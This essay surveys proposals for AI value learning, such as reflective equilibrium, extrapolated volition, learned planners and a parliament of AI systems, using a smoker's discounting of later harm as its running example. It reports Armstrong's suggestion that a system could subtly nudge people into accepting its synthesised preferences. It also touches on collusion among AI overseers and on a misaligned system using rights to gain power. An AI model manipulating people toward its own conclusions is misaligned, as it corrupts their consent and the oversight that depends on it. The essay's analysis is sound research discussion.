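People hold beliefs about their own values and revise them. Someone may pursue a goal for years and then decide that it was more of a social script than something he valued. The essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes that people treat pleasant and unpleasant reactions as evidence of what they value. In its example, a diner enjoys a dish called escamoles, then learns that it is ant larvae and feels disgust. He realises that he would feel disgust at eating any insect,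 whatever his values were, so he partly discounts the reaction.

The smoker could reason about a craving in the same way. Say she starts out 50% sure that she values smoking, and thinks that if she does, she would crave a cigarette on 95% of evenings. If she would crave one on only 10% of evenings without valuing smoking, tonight's craving should make her 90% sure that she values it. If nicotine would make her crave one on 90% of evenings even without valuing smoking, the same craving should leave her only 51% sure.

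Someone who discounts reactions whose causes lie outside her values needs some view about which causes those are. A diner might discount his disgust because it is automatic, but pain is automatic too, and hardly anyone would discount that. She could also explain away her guilt about smoking by attributing it to years of anti-smoking posters.

Her answers can also depend on the order of the designer's questions. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig whose title refers to a "norm of even-handedness", a phrase that suggests people adjust a later answer to be fair given an earlier one. A smoker who has just said that her brother may drink as much as he likes might defend her own smoking. If the designer asked about smoking first, she might call it a lapse and then be stricter about her brother's drinking.

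It isn't obvious which order brings out her real view, since wanting to treat herself and her brother alike is hardly a defect. The designer could ask her which one does, but her answer would also depend on the questions before it, which is Sextus's regress. Averaging the values from the two orders, −4 and +1, would give −1.5, which the smoker did not express in either order. However, one survey effect doesn't show how often order would change an answer about smoking, and a smoker who gave the same answer in both orders would be more convincing.

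### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium lets people start with judgements they don't fully trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with her considered judgements, which she makes when she is well informed, is not upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that explain these judgements, and revises the judgements or the principles where they conflict. In the narrow form, she makes only minor changes to her initial judgements. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about people and the world, and she may end up with a very different outlook.

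For example, the smoker judges that last night's cigarette was a mistake, and that she was right to spend a bonus on a holiday instead of her pension. She then considers the principle that later harm should always count in full. Under that principle the cigarette was a mistake, but so was the holiday, because she chose it by giving her old age half weight. She could accept the principle and change her mind about the holiday, reject it and conclude that neither choice was a mistake, or adopt a narrower principle, that half weight is a mistake only when an addiction causes it. All three positions are coherent. The cigarette is worth −4 to her if she accepts either principle and +1 if she rejects both.

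The conditions on considered judgements may determine the result before the test begins. A smoker at a kiosk is craving a cigarette and stands to gain from having one, so the conditions exclude what she thinks there and keep what she thinks at home. A designer who imposes these conditions has already assumed that craving distorts judgement, which is plausible but close to the assumption being tested.

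Some critics want to filter the starting judgements even more strictly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that the method works better if people keep judgements that may be distorted and assess them as part of the process. The smoker would then include her judgement at the kiosk and see whether she still accepted it at the end.

To guard against circular support, Norman Daniels added the requirement that a background theory rest on different judgements from those that support the principle. The smoker might defend her principle about addiction with a theory that cravings are not part of a person's true self. The theory gives the principle no extra support if her only reason for it is that last night's cigarette was a mistake, but it gives some if she bases it on how former smokers describe their old cravings.

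Philosophers disagree about whether reflective equilibrium solves the problem of the criterion. On one interpretation, considered judgements carry some weight just because a person holds them, so justification can stop with them, though she can still revise them. On the more common interpretation, judgements and principles justify each other in a large circle by fitting together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that starts from how things seem to a person, without requiring her to assume that the method is good. But she may then use the method to conclude that it is good. Some philosophers think such circles are harmless and others think they are vicious.

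Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that no neutral alternative exists. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, says that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgement somewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion about deriving values from behaviour, but they call reflective equilibrium underdefined and disputed. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, found almost no attempts to define it formally, and they offer their own model. An AI system would need a formal definition to determine which judgement to revise and when to stop.

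Even a precise method might lead two people to different equilibria. This could be acceptable for the smoker's own values, because she doesn't have to want what other people want. It is more serious for the designer, because her equilibrium about what counts as a mistake will affect everyone who uses her system.

### What people would want if they knew more and thought longer

Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and act on those wishes where they agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He and some other writers on AI use "reflective equilibrium" to mean the final, stable state that such thinking would reach, whereas philosophers usually mean one that a new argument could upset.

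This standard treats the smoker's half weight on later harm as an error if she would want to give that harm full weight once she had learned and thought enough. Peter Railton's account of a person's good gives the same result, but it concerns one person at a time. Yudkowsky's proposal covers everyone, so it depends on whether people's extrapolated wishes converge.

People's values might not converge as they reflect, even if they nearly agree to begin with. Imagine two people who think that later harm deserves 75% and 65% of its full weight. Suppose that anyone above 70% finds the arguments for patience more convincing and moves halfway towards full weight with each round of thinking, while anyone below 70% finds the arguments for living in the present more convincing and moves halfway towards half weight. After three rounds, the two people are at about 97% and 52%. At the start, both thought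 that smoking a cigarette with 6 units of pleasure and 10 of later harm was a slight mistake, which the first valued at −1.5 and the second at −0.5. They now value it at −3.7 and +0.8, so they disagree about whether it is a mistake at all. Real people may not think like this, but nobody has reflected for long enough to show whether they do.

If wishes diverged in this way, a system that acted only on shared wishes would have no instruction about the half weight, so its designers would have to choose a default. They would also have to decide how similar two wishes must be to count as the same. People from another culture might think the designers had imposed the resulting agreement.

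Extrapolation also requires the kind of assumption it is supposed to test. To work out what the smoker would want if she made fewer errors, the system needs a standard for which of her present reactions are errors. If it counts the half weight as an error, it will remove that weight, and the extrapolated smoker will want to quit. If it counts the half weight as part of her values, the extrapolated smoker may be happy to go on smoking. A more modest version would only add facts, but designers would still have to choose which facts to present first and how long to let people think.

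More thinking may not free the result from its starting point either. A process that started with people who had never heard of lung cancer could give them the facts about it but might still preserve their idea of how much a young smoker owes to herself at sixty. Lewis imagined a generation that gains the power to fix the values of everyone after it, and he called the few who would use that power "conditioners". Discussing this, Carlsmith remarks that coherent extrapolated volition merely gives the influence to the arbitrary preferences of people alive now. Even a democratic process that included all of them would leave out the far larger number of people who might live later.

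### A truth that does not depend on anyone's attitudes

A stance-independent truth about value would not depend on anyone's attitudes. Bartle (2022) argues in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that such truths exist, and that murder, for instance, is wrong whatever any person or community thinks. His examples of normative claims include a prudential one, that you ought not to smoke because it is bad for you. If that were true independently of anyone's attitudes, smoking would be a mistake even for a smoker who still wanted to smoke after unlimited reflection.

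People would still have to use their own judgement to find such truths. Bartle thinks they do this by reasoning, much as they know that 2 + 3 = 5, because nobody can see or hear that a murder is wrong. He accepts that evolution has probably strongly shaped many normative beliefs, and proposes a way to guard against the distortion. Carlsmith thinks the strongest objection to moral realism is that people lack access to moral facts. But he points out that a similar objection applies to mathematics, and that a good explanation of how people know mathematics might weaken the objection to moral realism.

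A designer who believes that there are stance-independent truths still has to work out what they are. Bartle notes that realists include utilitarians, virtue ethicists and people who believe in divine commands. He himself thinks the right action is the one that impartially maximises valuable mental states. If being impartial includes treating the smoker's present and future alike, she is wrong to give her future half weight. Another realist might believe that adults are entitled to care less about their old age.

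Even the correct moral theory might not answer the designer's question. A smoker could value smoking more than her health although it is bad for her. An assistant that followed the moral truth would then overrule her values, even if it had learned them accurately.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Designers who cannot agree on an assumption might still agree on a fair way to choose one. Rawls imagined an "original position" in which people agree on principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their social positions (Wikipedia, *Reflective equilibrium*). For value learning, the veil would also have to hide how patient the choosers are and where they grew up.

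Suppose the choosers know that the half weight is an error for some smokers and part of the values of others, but that assistants cannot tell which are which. A chooser who wants to limit her worst possible loss will prefer withholding, where the largest loss is 1, to buying, where it is 4. She can do slightly better by having assistants buy a fifth of the cigarettes at random, which would give every smoker an average loss of 0.8. A chooser who cares about the average across all smokers will prefer buying if the half weight is an error for only 10% of them, because buying then has an average loss of 0.4 and withholding 0.9.

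The result therefore depends on the choosers' attitude to risk, which the veil of ignorance does not specify. The choosers also have to accept the figures for each smoker's loss, which depend on what that smoker values and on a common scale for comparing smokers. Someone behind the veil who doesn't know where she grew up still has a human brain, with whatever assumptions came from natural selection.

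Choosing an assumption fairly would at least answer a smoker's complaint that designers had picked a definition to suit themselves. It would not show that the assumption is true, because fair people can make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether people find a device like the original position useful depends on whether it fits their judgements in wide reflective equilibrium. People who believe that elders should decide such matters may see no reason to ignore who the elders are. Real negotiation among the people affected is another possible procedure, but it would also rest on a view of what is fair.

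### Which standards can check one another

| Standard | What goes into it | Result for the smoker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across cultures | Many people's opinions about what counts as a mistake | −4 if most call the half weight an error | Everyone may have inherited the same error |
| Her own answers | What she says about her choices and about her earlier answers | −4 or +1, depending on what she says | Wording and order can change her answers |
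| Reflective equilibrium | Considered judgements, principles and background theories | −4 or +1, depending on what she revises | More than one result is coherent |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The wishes of people alive now and a prediction of how they would change | −4 if she would come to want full weight, but no shared answer if people diverge | The prediction may already assume which reactions are errors |
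| Stance-independent truth | Whatever people can discover by moral reasoning | A mistake if smoking is bad for her, even if she values it | People cannot check their reasoning against the truth |
| Veil of ignorance | The choices of people who do not know their position or upbringing | Buying or withholding, depending on attitudes to risk | A fair choice may still be wrong |

Two standards can check each other if the same cause is unlikely to distort both. The smoker's own answers, her reflective equilibrium and her extrapolated wishes all start from what she thinks now. If years of seeing anti-smoking posters gave her a guilt that does not reflect her values, that guilt could affect all three, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Reflection might still correct some errors in a quick answer.

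The opinions of people from other cultures are a better check on her answers. The order of an interviewer's questions or a good dinner the night before might affect her answers, but not those of people on another continent. She can also check their opinions, because she may have reasons for smoking that they don't know about. Comparing cultures is also the best available check on the designer, who could easily reflect alone and still keep the habits of Stockholm.

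The veil of ignorance is useful against self-interest. A patient majority could vote to treat impatience as an error and lose nothing themselves, but behind the veil any of them might turn out to be impatient, so they would have to consider what impatient people would lose. They would still rely on their own idea of fairness, so the veil is a weaker check on the influence of their upbringing.

Suppose the smoker calls the half weight an error on different days and whichever order the questions are asked in, and people who grew up elsewhere agree that she is making an error. The designer can then be fairly confident that neither the interview nor a local upbringing produced the answer, but cannot rule out a bias that all of them inherited. Only a standard that did not depend on human judgement could reveal that bias. A stance-independent truth would provide one only if people could recognise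 it without relying on the judgements in question.

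## Learning the assumptions from data or staying uncertain about them

Since no standard can rule out a bias that everyone shares, some researchers have tried to reduce what designers must assume. A system might learn how people plan from the data it uses to learn their values. Or it might consider more than one interpretation of a person and account for each when it acts.

### Learning how people plan

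Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses it. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A system that instead blamed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that he could write it again.

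Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the network could not learn the planner without some assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. The system could still conclude that someone who does everything right holds the opposite values and always picks the worst option by those values. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to a perfect planner or that the system already knows what the person values in some of the tasks.

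If the person's rewards are known for some tasks, the network learns from those tasks how the person turns rewards into behaviour. The system then searches for rewards that make the network predict what the person did in the other tasks. If no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners. The system uses this network to estimate the person's rewards roughly, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour better.

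The researchers tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people, who moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds made no random errors: a perfect planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one who saw only a few steps ahead, one who was overconfident about where their moves would take them, and one who was underconfident about it. The other six planned in the same ways but made random errors. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards.

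| How the system models the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| A network trained to imitate a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| A network trained to imitate a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| A network that learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| A network that starts as a perfect planner and then adjusts | 86.4% |
| The same, but without starting as a perfect planner | 2.6% |
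| An exact calculation, with no network | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. However, a network only approximates planning, which reduces the reward it recovers. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, and the two learning methods recovered 86.9% and 88.5%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation averaged about 96% for simulated people who made no random errors but only 48% for those who did, so it did worse overall than both learning methods. Since real people make random errors, the comparison with a perfect planner probably overstates the case for exact calculation.

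The network that scored 2.6%, which did not start as a perfect planner, was the best at predicting behaviour for all 12 kinds of simulated people. The researchers tested this by moving the walls of the grids, keeping the rewards the same, and checking how often each method predicted the next move. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, this network predicted 72.4% of the moves, against 63.6% for the version that started as a perfect planner. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned almost nothing about what people valued.

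The added assumption determines how much the system concludes smoking is worth to the smoker. A system that starts by assuming she plans perfectly can explain her purchases by a pleasure of 11 and a later harm of 10, so smoking is worth +1 to her. If more data showed that she gives later harm half weight, the assumption that she plans almost perfectly would favour treating the half weight as part of her values, and smoking would still be worth +1.

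If the system learns from tasks with known rewards, somebody has to supply those rewards. Suppose the designers set the rewards for her pension choices by assuming that money at sixty is worth as much to her as money now. The network will learn that she wrongly halves later rewards, and the system will value her cigarettes at −4. The supervised method that Schwarzer and colleagues proposed in 2025 also depends on known rewards.

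A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested scoring each pair of planner and reward function on how well it predicts behaviour, how simple both parts are, and how much reward the function gives to what people do. The last criterion would rule out many absurd pairs, but it would also lower the score of the −4 reading for every cigarette the smoker buys.

Shah and colleagues call their first assumption very strong, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. A smoker might count later harm at half its value when buying cigarettes and still plan her pension carefully. The researchers used simulated people because they needed to know the true rewards to check the results, and nobody knows the true rewards of real people.

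### Inferring values from other values

Behaviour reveals only some of what a person cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of someone who values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. A music service can predict what a listener will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but comparing people this way doesn't work for events that have never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

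He proposes that a system infer values from other values. People want many things because they expect them to lead to something else they want. If o is an outcome, its total value to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over other outcomes x,

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the person's expected value from x, according to her own beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is 0.15 × 100 = 15. If she also dislikes injections by 2, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her.

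Standard IRL might infer from Miriam's flu vaccination simply that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A system with that reward function would keep booking vaccinations even if she later turned out to be immune. A system that had recorded that she wanted to avoid flu would stop, and could also infer that she would welcome other ways of avoiding it.

An assistant could use the same method to learn more about the smoker. If she jogs, eats well and has her blood pressure checked, she probably values her health. But this method assumes that people's values fit each other, just as IRL assumes that their actions fit their values. The system must still decide whether the pleasure of smoking outweighs her health or whether she fails to act on her concern for her health when she buys cigarettes. Her jogging would be better evidence if the designer knew how much weight she gave to her later health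 when she decided to jog.

de Font-Reaulx offers a conceptual argument with no experiment, and leaves one question open. Suppose a person smokes only because he wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects his health. If the pleasure is 6 and he thinks the harm is 2, smoking is worth +4 by his own beliefs. If the harm is really 10, it is worth −4. A system that represents his beliefs separately from his values can calculate both figures, but its designers have to decide which one it should act on.

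### Learning group by group

Designers who worry that one set of values will not suit everyone could train a separate system for each culture. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI* with 300 US residents, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to behave more altruistically because earlier research had found US Latinos to be more collectivistic.

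Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which each player runs one side of a kitchen and earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered. A round lasted 60 seconds. The other chef was a computer program, though participants did not know this. It had to walk further to fetch onions, and it called for help whenever it passed the counter between the two sides empty-handed. A participant could leave an onion on the counter, but this took time away from making soup.

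In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the variation within either group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21).

Oliveira and colleagues then used IRL to learn a reward function from each group's play. They report that AI agents trained on a group's data acquired its average level of altruism. According to the University of Washington (2025), agents trained on the Latino data were also more altruistic in a separate scenario, when deciding whether to donate money to someone in need. This suggests the learned rewards covered something more general than passing onions. Whether those rewards captured the participants' values depends partly on whether the participants would have donated in the same pattern.

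An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), describes using maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes noisy rationality, for all its data. The researchers therefore modeled both groups with the same planner, so any difference in how the groups planned would have appeared as a difference in what they valued.

For example, suppose one player shares on 24% of occasions and another on 14%. If an observer assumes a temperature of 1 for both, he infers that sharing is worth −1.15 to the first player and −1.82 to the second, so the first seems to care more about helping. But sharing could be worth −1.82 to both if the first player is more careless, since with a temperature of 1.57 she would share on about 24% of occasions.

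The researchers recorded every move, so they could check whether a player was careless elsewhere in the game. A consistent misjudgement would be harder to find. For example, a player who underestimates how long it takes to pass an onion will share more without caring more about the other chef.

Recent experience also affected sharing. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, and a random half of them received onions from the other chef. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others' sharing did not change significantly. One minute in a game is unlikely to have changed how their upbringing shaped their values, but it may have changed what they expected from the other player or what seemed fair. An IRL system that assumed a fixed planner would record any of these as a change in reward.

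Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggested that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before using it there. People vary widely within each group, so such a model would misjudge many individuals. The tuning would also adapt only the values. To adapt the planner too, the company would need evidence of which choices each group makes by mistake, and it would have to choose who decides what counts as a mistake.

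### Synthesising one person's preferences

Armstrong accepts that designers have to supply assumptions, and describes his research agenda as essentially a way of defining them. He aims to combine one person's preferences at a given time into a single reward function. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes to a podcast episode, the AI system does most of the inferring, but people must build in the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences.

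The process starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her mind between two situations that differ in one respect. At the kiosk, the smoker compares having a cigarette in the next ten minutes with not having one. At home, she compares being healthy at sixty with being ill. The system has to find these comparisons in her thinking and work out what they refer to in the world. Because this uses information beyond her policy, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule it out.

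The system then sorts the partial preferences into those about the world, those about what kind of person she wants to be, and meta-preferences, which are about her other preferences. Her wish that she did not crave cigarettes is a meta-preference. Next, the system groups similar preferences, extends them to situations she has never considered, and adds them together, giving each a weight that her meta-preferences can change.

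The weights can determine whether the smoker's overall value for a cigarette is positive or negative. Suppose she values a cigarette at +1 when she thinks about it at the kiosk and at −4 when she thinks about it at home. With equal weights, the average is −1.5. If the designers weight preferences by how strongly she feels them, and the craving feels six times as strong as the preference she has at home, the average is (6 × 1 − 4) ÷ 7, or about +0.3. If her wish to be free of the craving then halves the craving's weight, the average is (3 × 1 − 4) ÷ 4 = −0.25. The designers decide whether to weight by strength of feeling and how far a meta-preference like this wish can change the weights.

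A person's meta-preferences cannot determine the whole method, because some of them conflict and some reinforce themselves. For example, a preference for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a process that followed it might give it more weight at each step until it overrode everything else. The agenda therefore starts with a fixed way of combining preferences and lets certain meta-preferences modify it in specified ways.

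It also sets a rule for desires based on false beliefs. If someone wants a relationship only because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the system counts happiness and respect as his preferences and steers him away from the relationship. By the same rule, the system would not help a man smoke if he smoked only because he was wrong about the risks.

Armstrong wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant, and safe even if designers make some of these choices differently. For the smoker, reasonable choices gave anything from −1.5 to +0.3, so whether she should have the cigarette depended on which choices were made. The agenda is mainly meant to prevent much worse outcomes. A system that ended all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain would violate so many of people's partial preferences that it would be ruled out under almost any reasonable weighting.

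Extending preferences to new situations is a serious difficulty. One critic said that he values good conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. He did not see how standard machine learning could tell him, and Armstrong agreed that it could not yet. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, which led him to think there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

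People might also reject the result just because a machine produced it, and insist that their true preferences were slightly different. Armstrong suggested that designers who were confident the result was safe might want the system to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. A commenter replied that people would trust the system less if they found out, and that it would be better to let them change the result and learn from the consequences. If the system does nudge people, their later approval is poor evidence that it combined their preferences well.

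All this covers only one person. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up everyone's results, weighted by how strongly each person feels. This is difficult partly because many preferences, such as a wish to spread a religion, concern how other people live. The designers would have to decide whether a neighbour's strong wish that nobody should smoke counts against a smoker's wish to smoke.

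### Acting while uncertain

An assistant that cannot tell whether the half weight is an error can still choose sensibly between its options. Let q be the probability that it is an error. A cigarette is then worth −4 to the smoker with probability q and +1 with probability 1 − q, so the expected value of supplying it is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4) = 1 − 5q.

Withholding it is worth 0, so the two options are equal at q = 0.2.

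The assistant could also ask her first. Suppose the time and annoyance of asking subtract 0.5, and her answer is always right. The assistant supplies the cigarette only if the half weight is part of her values, so asking is worth (1 − q) × 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 − q. Asking is the best option when q is between 0.125 and 0.5.

| Probability of an error | Supply | Withhold | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
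| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 40% | −1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | −0.10 |

Asking looks even better if one answer settles many purchases. If her answer stays true for ten cigarettes, asking lowers the payoff by 0.05 per cigarette and is the best choice whenever q is between 0.0125 and 0.95.

How much asking helps depends on how reliable the smoker's answers are. Suppose she gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever reading is correct. If the assistant asks before every cigarette and does what she says, the expected value is 0.8 × (1 − q) − 0.8 × q − 0.5 = 0.3 − 1.6q, which is never better than both of the other options. Even at q = 0.2, where asking helps most, she must be right more than 81% of the time for asking to be the best option. The designer cannot measure how often she is right by comparing her answers with her purchases, because the purchases fit both readings.

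The calculation also puts the two readings on one scale. It treats the pleasure as worth 6 on both, which makes the later harm worth 10 if the half weight is an error and 5 if it is part of her values. A designer could instead treat the harm as worth 10 on both, which would double all the figures on the second reading and make a cigarette worth 12 − 10 = +2. The expected value of supplying it would then be 2 − 6q, so the assistant should supply it whenever q was below a third instead of a fifth. Nothing in the smoker's behaviour shows which scale is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also suggests that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. If pleasure now and health later are incommensurable, even the figures for a single reading are doubtful.

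The designer also has to choose a starting value for q. Both readings predict the same purchases, so an assistant that starts with q at 0.3 will still have it at 0.3 after watching the smoker buy a thousand packets. A designer from Stockholm might start q at 0.9 and one from Buenos Aires at 0.1. Their assistants would treat the same smoker differently for as long as they learned only from her purchases. Uncertainty lets designers allow for being wrong, but how uncertain they are may still depend on where they grew up.

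### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad doubt that IRL alone can deal with debunking arguments. Even a system that had learned the right values might abandon them when it encountered one. They consider using IRL to learn how people reason well about debunking arguments, so that the system could handle new ones. But experts disagree about the answers, few examples exist, and it would be hard to check how the system generalised from them. They think a version of IRL in which the system is uncertain of its goal and learns it by cooperating with people faces much the same challenges.

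They think it is safer for a powerful system to change its values too little than too much, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make almost any safe system dangerous, while a good one would not fix a system that was already dangerous. They also want overseers to be able to correct the system's mistakes.

They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks. Designers could produce the differences by varying the members' training data, architecture or instructions. No member can act on the world alone, and the parliament acts only when a majority of members, or perhaps all of them, vote to do so. If a debunking argument persuades some members to do something terrible, others should still be unconvinced, so the parliament will do nothing. Overseers can later replace members that blocked something useful.

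Dale and Saad describe a test that they did not run. Designers would fine-tune (further train) three copies of the language model GPT-4 to respond like people with very different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, someone who puts moral duties first, and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies would then see invented evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved. They would vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person did not exist. This parliament of copies would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

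A pass would be weak evidence that the parliament handles debunking arguments well. Developers train language models to refuse to help with killing, so all three copies might vote against it without considering the argument. A harder test would use a question on which the models had no such training, such as whether an assistant should treat impatience as an error.

The protection also depends on members making different mistakes. Suppose a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of three members. If they judge independently, it persuades all three 0.1% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it does so 10% of the time. Three copies of one model were first trained on the same text, and fine-tuning them differently may not change much of what they learned from it. Even models from different companies learn mostly from human writing, so every member could share an assumption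 that all humans hold.

Debate between members could correct some errors, but Dale and Saad warn that it could also lead to groupthink or collusion. They suggest having members reason and vote separately, or splitting the parliament into one chamber that debates and one that does not. Humans could also have a veto.

Requiring more members to agree makes useful action less likely. If each member has an independent 90% chance of approving a good proposal, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, and ten members 35% of the time. Dale and Saad propose measuring this trade-off in simulations, and perhaps training one system to imitate the parliament's decisions with less computation.

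They acknowledge that the approach suits situations where waiting is safer than acting, which it often isn't in combat or on a motorway. It can also be unclear what counts as waiting. If the smoker's assistant needs unanimous approval to buy each packet, a divided parliament will leave her without cigarettes, but if the assistant needs unanimous approval to cancel a standing order, the same division will keep them coming.

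## Defining the target by evolutionary theory or by agreement

Learned planners, calculations under uncertainty and parliaments of AI systems are all ways to find out what people value, or to act when nobody is sure. Two other proposals change what the system has to find out. One defines human values by the evolution that produced them, so their origin is no longer an objection. The other abandons a single account of human preferences and has the people affected by an AI system agree on how it should behave.

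### Human values as evolved preferences

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with the problem that developers want AI systems to learn human values but have no clear definition of "human values". Its author thinks coherent extrapolated volition is too loosely specified to provide one, since nobody can be sure whether people's wishes would converge, or on what.

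One proposal is that human values are the preferences about outcomes that humans have as evolutionary adaptations. Some of these preferences help a person or her relatives survive and reproduce. Others are compromises that let unrelated people live together. For example, someone may want all the money in the town's bank vaults but accept that most of it isn't hers and that her neighbours would punish her for taking it. Evolutionary psychology studies both kinds of preference, and its branch evolutionary moral psychology studies the compromises.

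The definition is descriptive. When the author writes that people should be fair, this usually means only that humans have evolved to judge that they should. An AI system could therefore research human values as a scientific question without first settling what is really right. The author assumes this would happen late in AI development, when systems were already close enough to aligned to try to answer the question accurately.

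Under this definition, evidence that natural selection gave everyone a preference is evidence that the preference is a human value, so the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad examined can't show that it isn't one. The definition itself is still open to doubt. A designer who learns that selection gave people a taste for revenge can accept that revenge is a human value and still ask why an AI system should promote it.

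### One clear verdict and one silence

Shared adaptations do not rank every pair of outcomes, so the author describes them as a partial ordering instead of a utility function (a formula that gives every outcome a score). A utility function U is compatible with the ordering if

U(x) > U(y) whenever the shared intuitions rank x above y.

Suppose there are three possible futures: one in which AI systems have killed everyone, one in which people live in a society with a great deal of personal freedom, and one in which they live in a close-knit society that expects more conformity. Human intuitions firmly rank both societies above extinction but don't rank one society above the other. Of the six ways to rank the three futures without ties, only the two that put extinction last are compatible with these intuitions. Two AI systems that each followed a different one of these rankings would both refuse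 to kill everyone, but they could disagree about every law that gave up some privacy for the sake of order.

The author expects this silence, because a flexible species should form societies that suit their circumstances. In the comments, the author adds that a conditional rule might fill some of it. If people who grew up in dangerous times consistently cared more about cohesion, that tendency might be an adaptation. The definition would then give cohesion more weight for anyone whose society was in danger while they were growing up.

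This clause would count the effect of upbringing as part of what humans value, so two people could share the same evolved values and want opposite laws. But researchers would have to show that natural selection produced the tendency. Frightened children might grow up to value order because they learned that disorder is dangerous, even if humans never evolved to switch between the two kinds of society.

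The author also counts fairness and the avoidance of incest among the clear verdicts. These are less clear in practice, since the scope of the incest rule varies. The author also doesn't decide what to do if 2 to 4% of people carry genes that give them different values. One commenter thought the split might be much closer to even on questions where people can't each have their own way, and pointed out that shared genetics still produces several blood types. If half of humanity had inherited one view and half the other, the shared ordering would not settle any of their disagreements.

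### Errors from a changed environment

The author wanted a theory of human values to explain when people are wrong about their values. Evolutionary psychologists have such a theory, called mismatch, in which adaptations that suited hunter-gatherers in Africa suit an industrial society less well. A strong appetite for sugar and fat helped when both were scarce but now contributes to diabetes and heart attacks.

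The author considers what AI systems might do about this appetite. They could respect it, follow the values people would have if they had evolved perfectly for modern life, or find a compromise. They could also develop better versions of the weight-loss drug Ozempic, so that the appetite no longer did much harm. The author concedes that evolutionary psychology can't be used to choose between these options, because it predicts best when behaviour has reached an equilibrium.

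The author bases an answer on what people already do. They let each other eat what they like when little is at stake, but when more is at stake they put warning labels on food and nag each other, which most of them want because they also want to live. The author would therefore have AI systems discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had also evolved a little further. One commenter observed that this continues coherent extrapolated volition instead of replacing it. The author agreed that the essay's subtitle had oversimplified, but argued that evolutionary psychology is a firmer starting point for researchers. On this account, reflection is itself an adaptation, and people need it mainly when their other adaptations misfire.

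Evolutionary mismatch gives the designer a reason to distrust the smoker's craving, since her reward circuits evolved in a world without cigarettes. Her tendency to give later harm only half weight is harder to classify, because the designer can't call it a misfire without saying what it fails to achieve.

Reproductive success would be a poor answer, since it hardly counts an illness that comes after a smoker has had her children. It would also make contraception a far worse mistake than smoking, because a woman who has one child with contraception but would have had four without it has reduced her number of children by three quarters. Very few people would want an assistant that acted on this measure. The author's appeal to reflection avoids this result, but it also means that reflection decides what counts as an error, and evolutionary theory only suggests where to look.

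The same difficulty arises with concern for AI systems. People naturally respond to an intelligent machine as they would to another person. The author calls this a maladaptive category error, because people construct such machines and could build them to want nothing for themselves. Giving rights to a badly aligned system could also help it take power. A commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters regardless of evolution, and that caring about a machine doesn't commit anyone to letting it endanger humanity. People could, for instance, store such systems until they could look after them properly.

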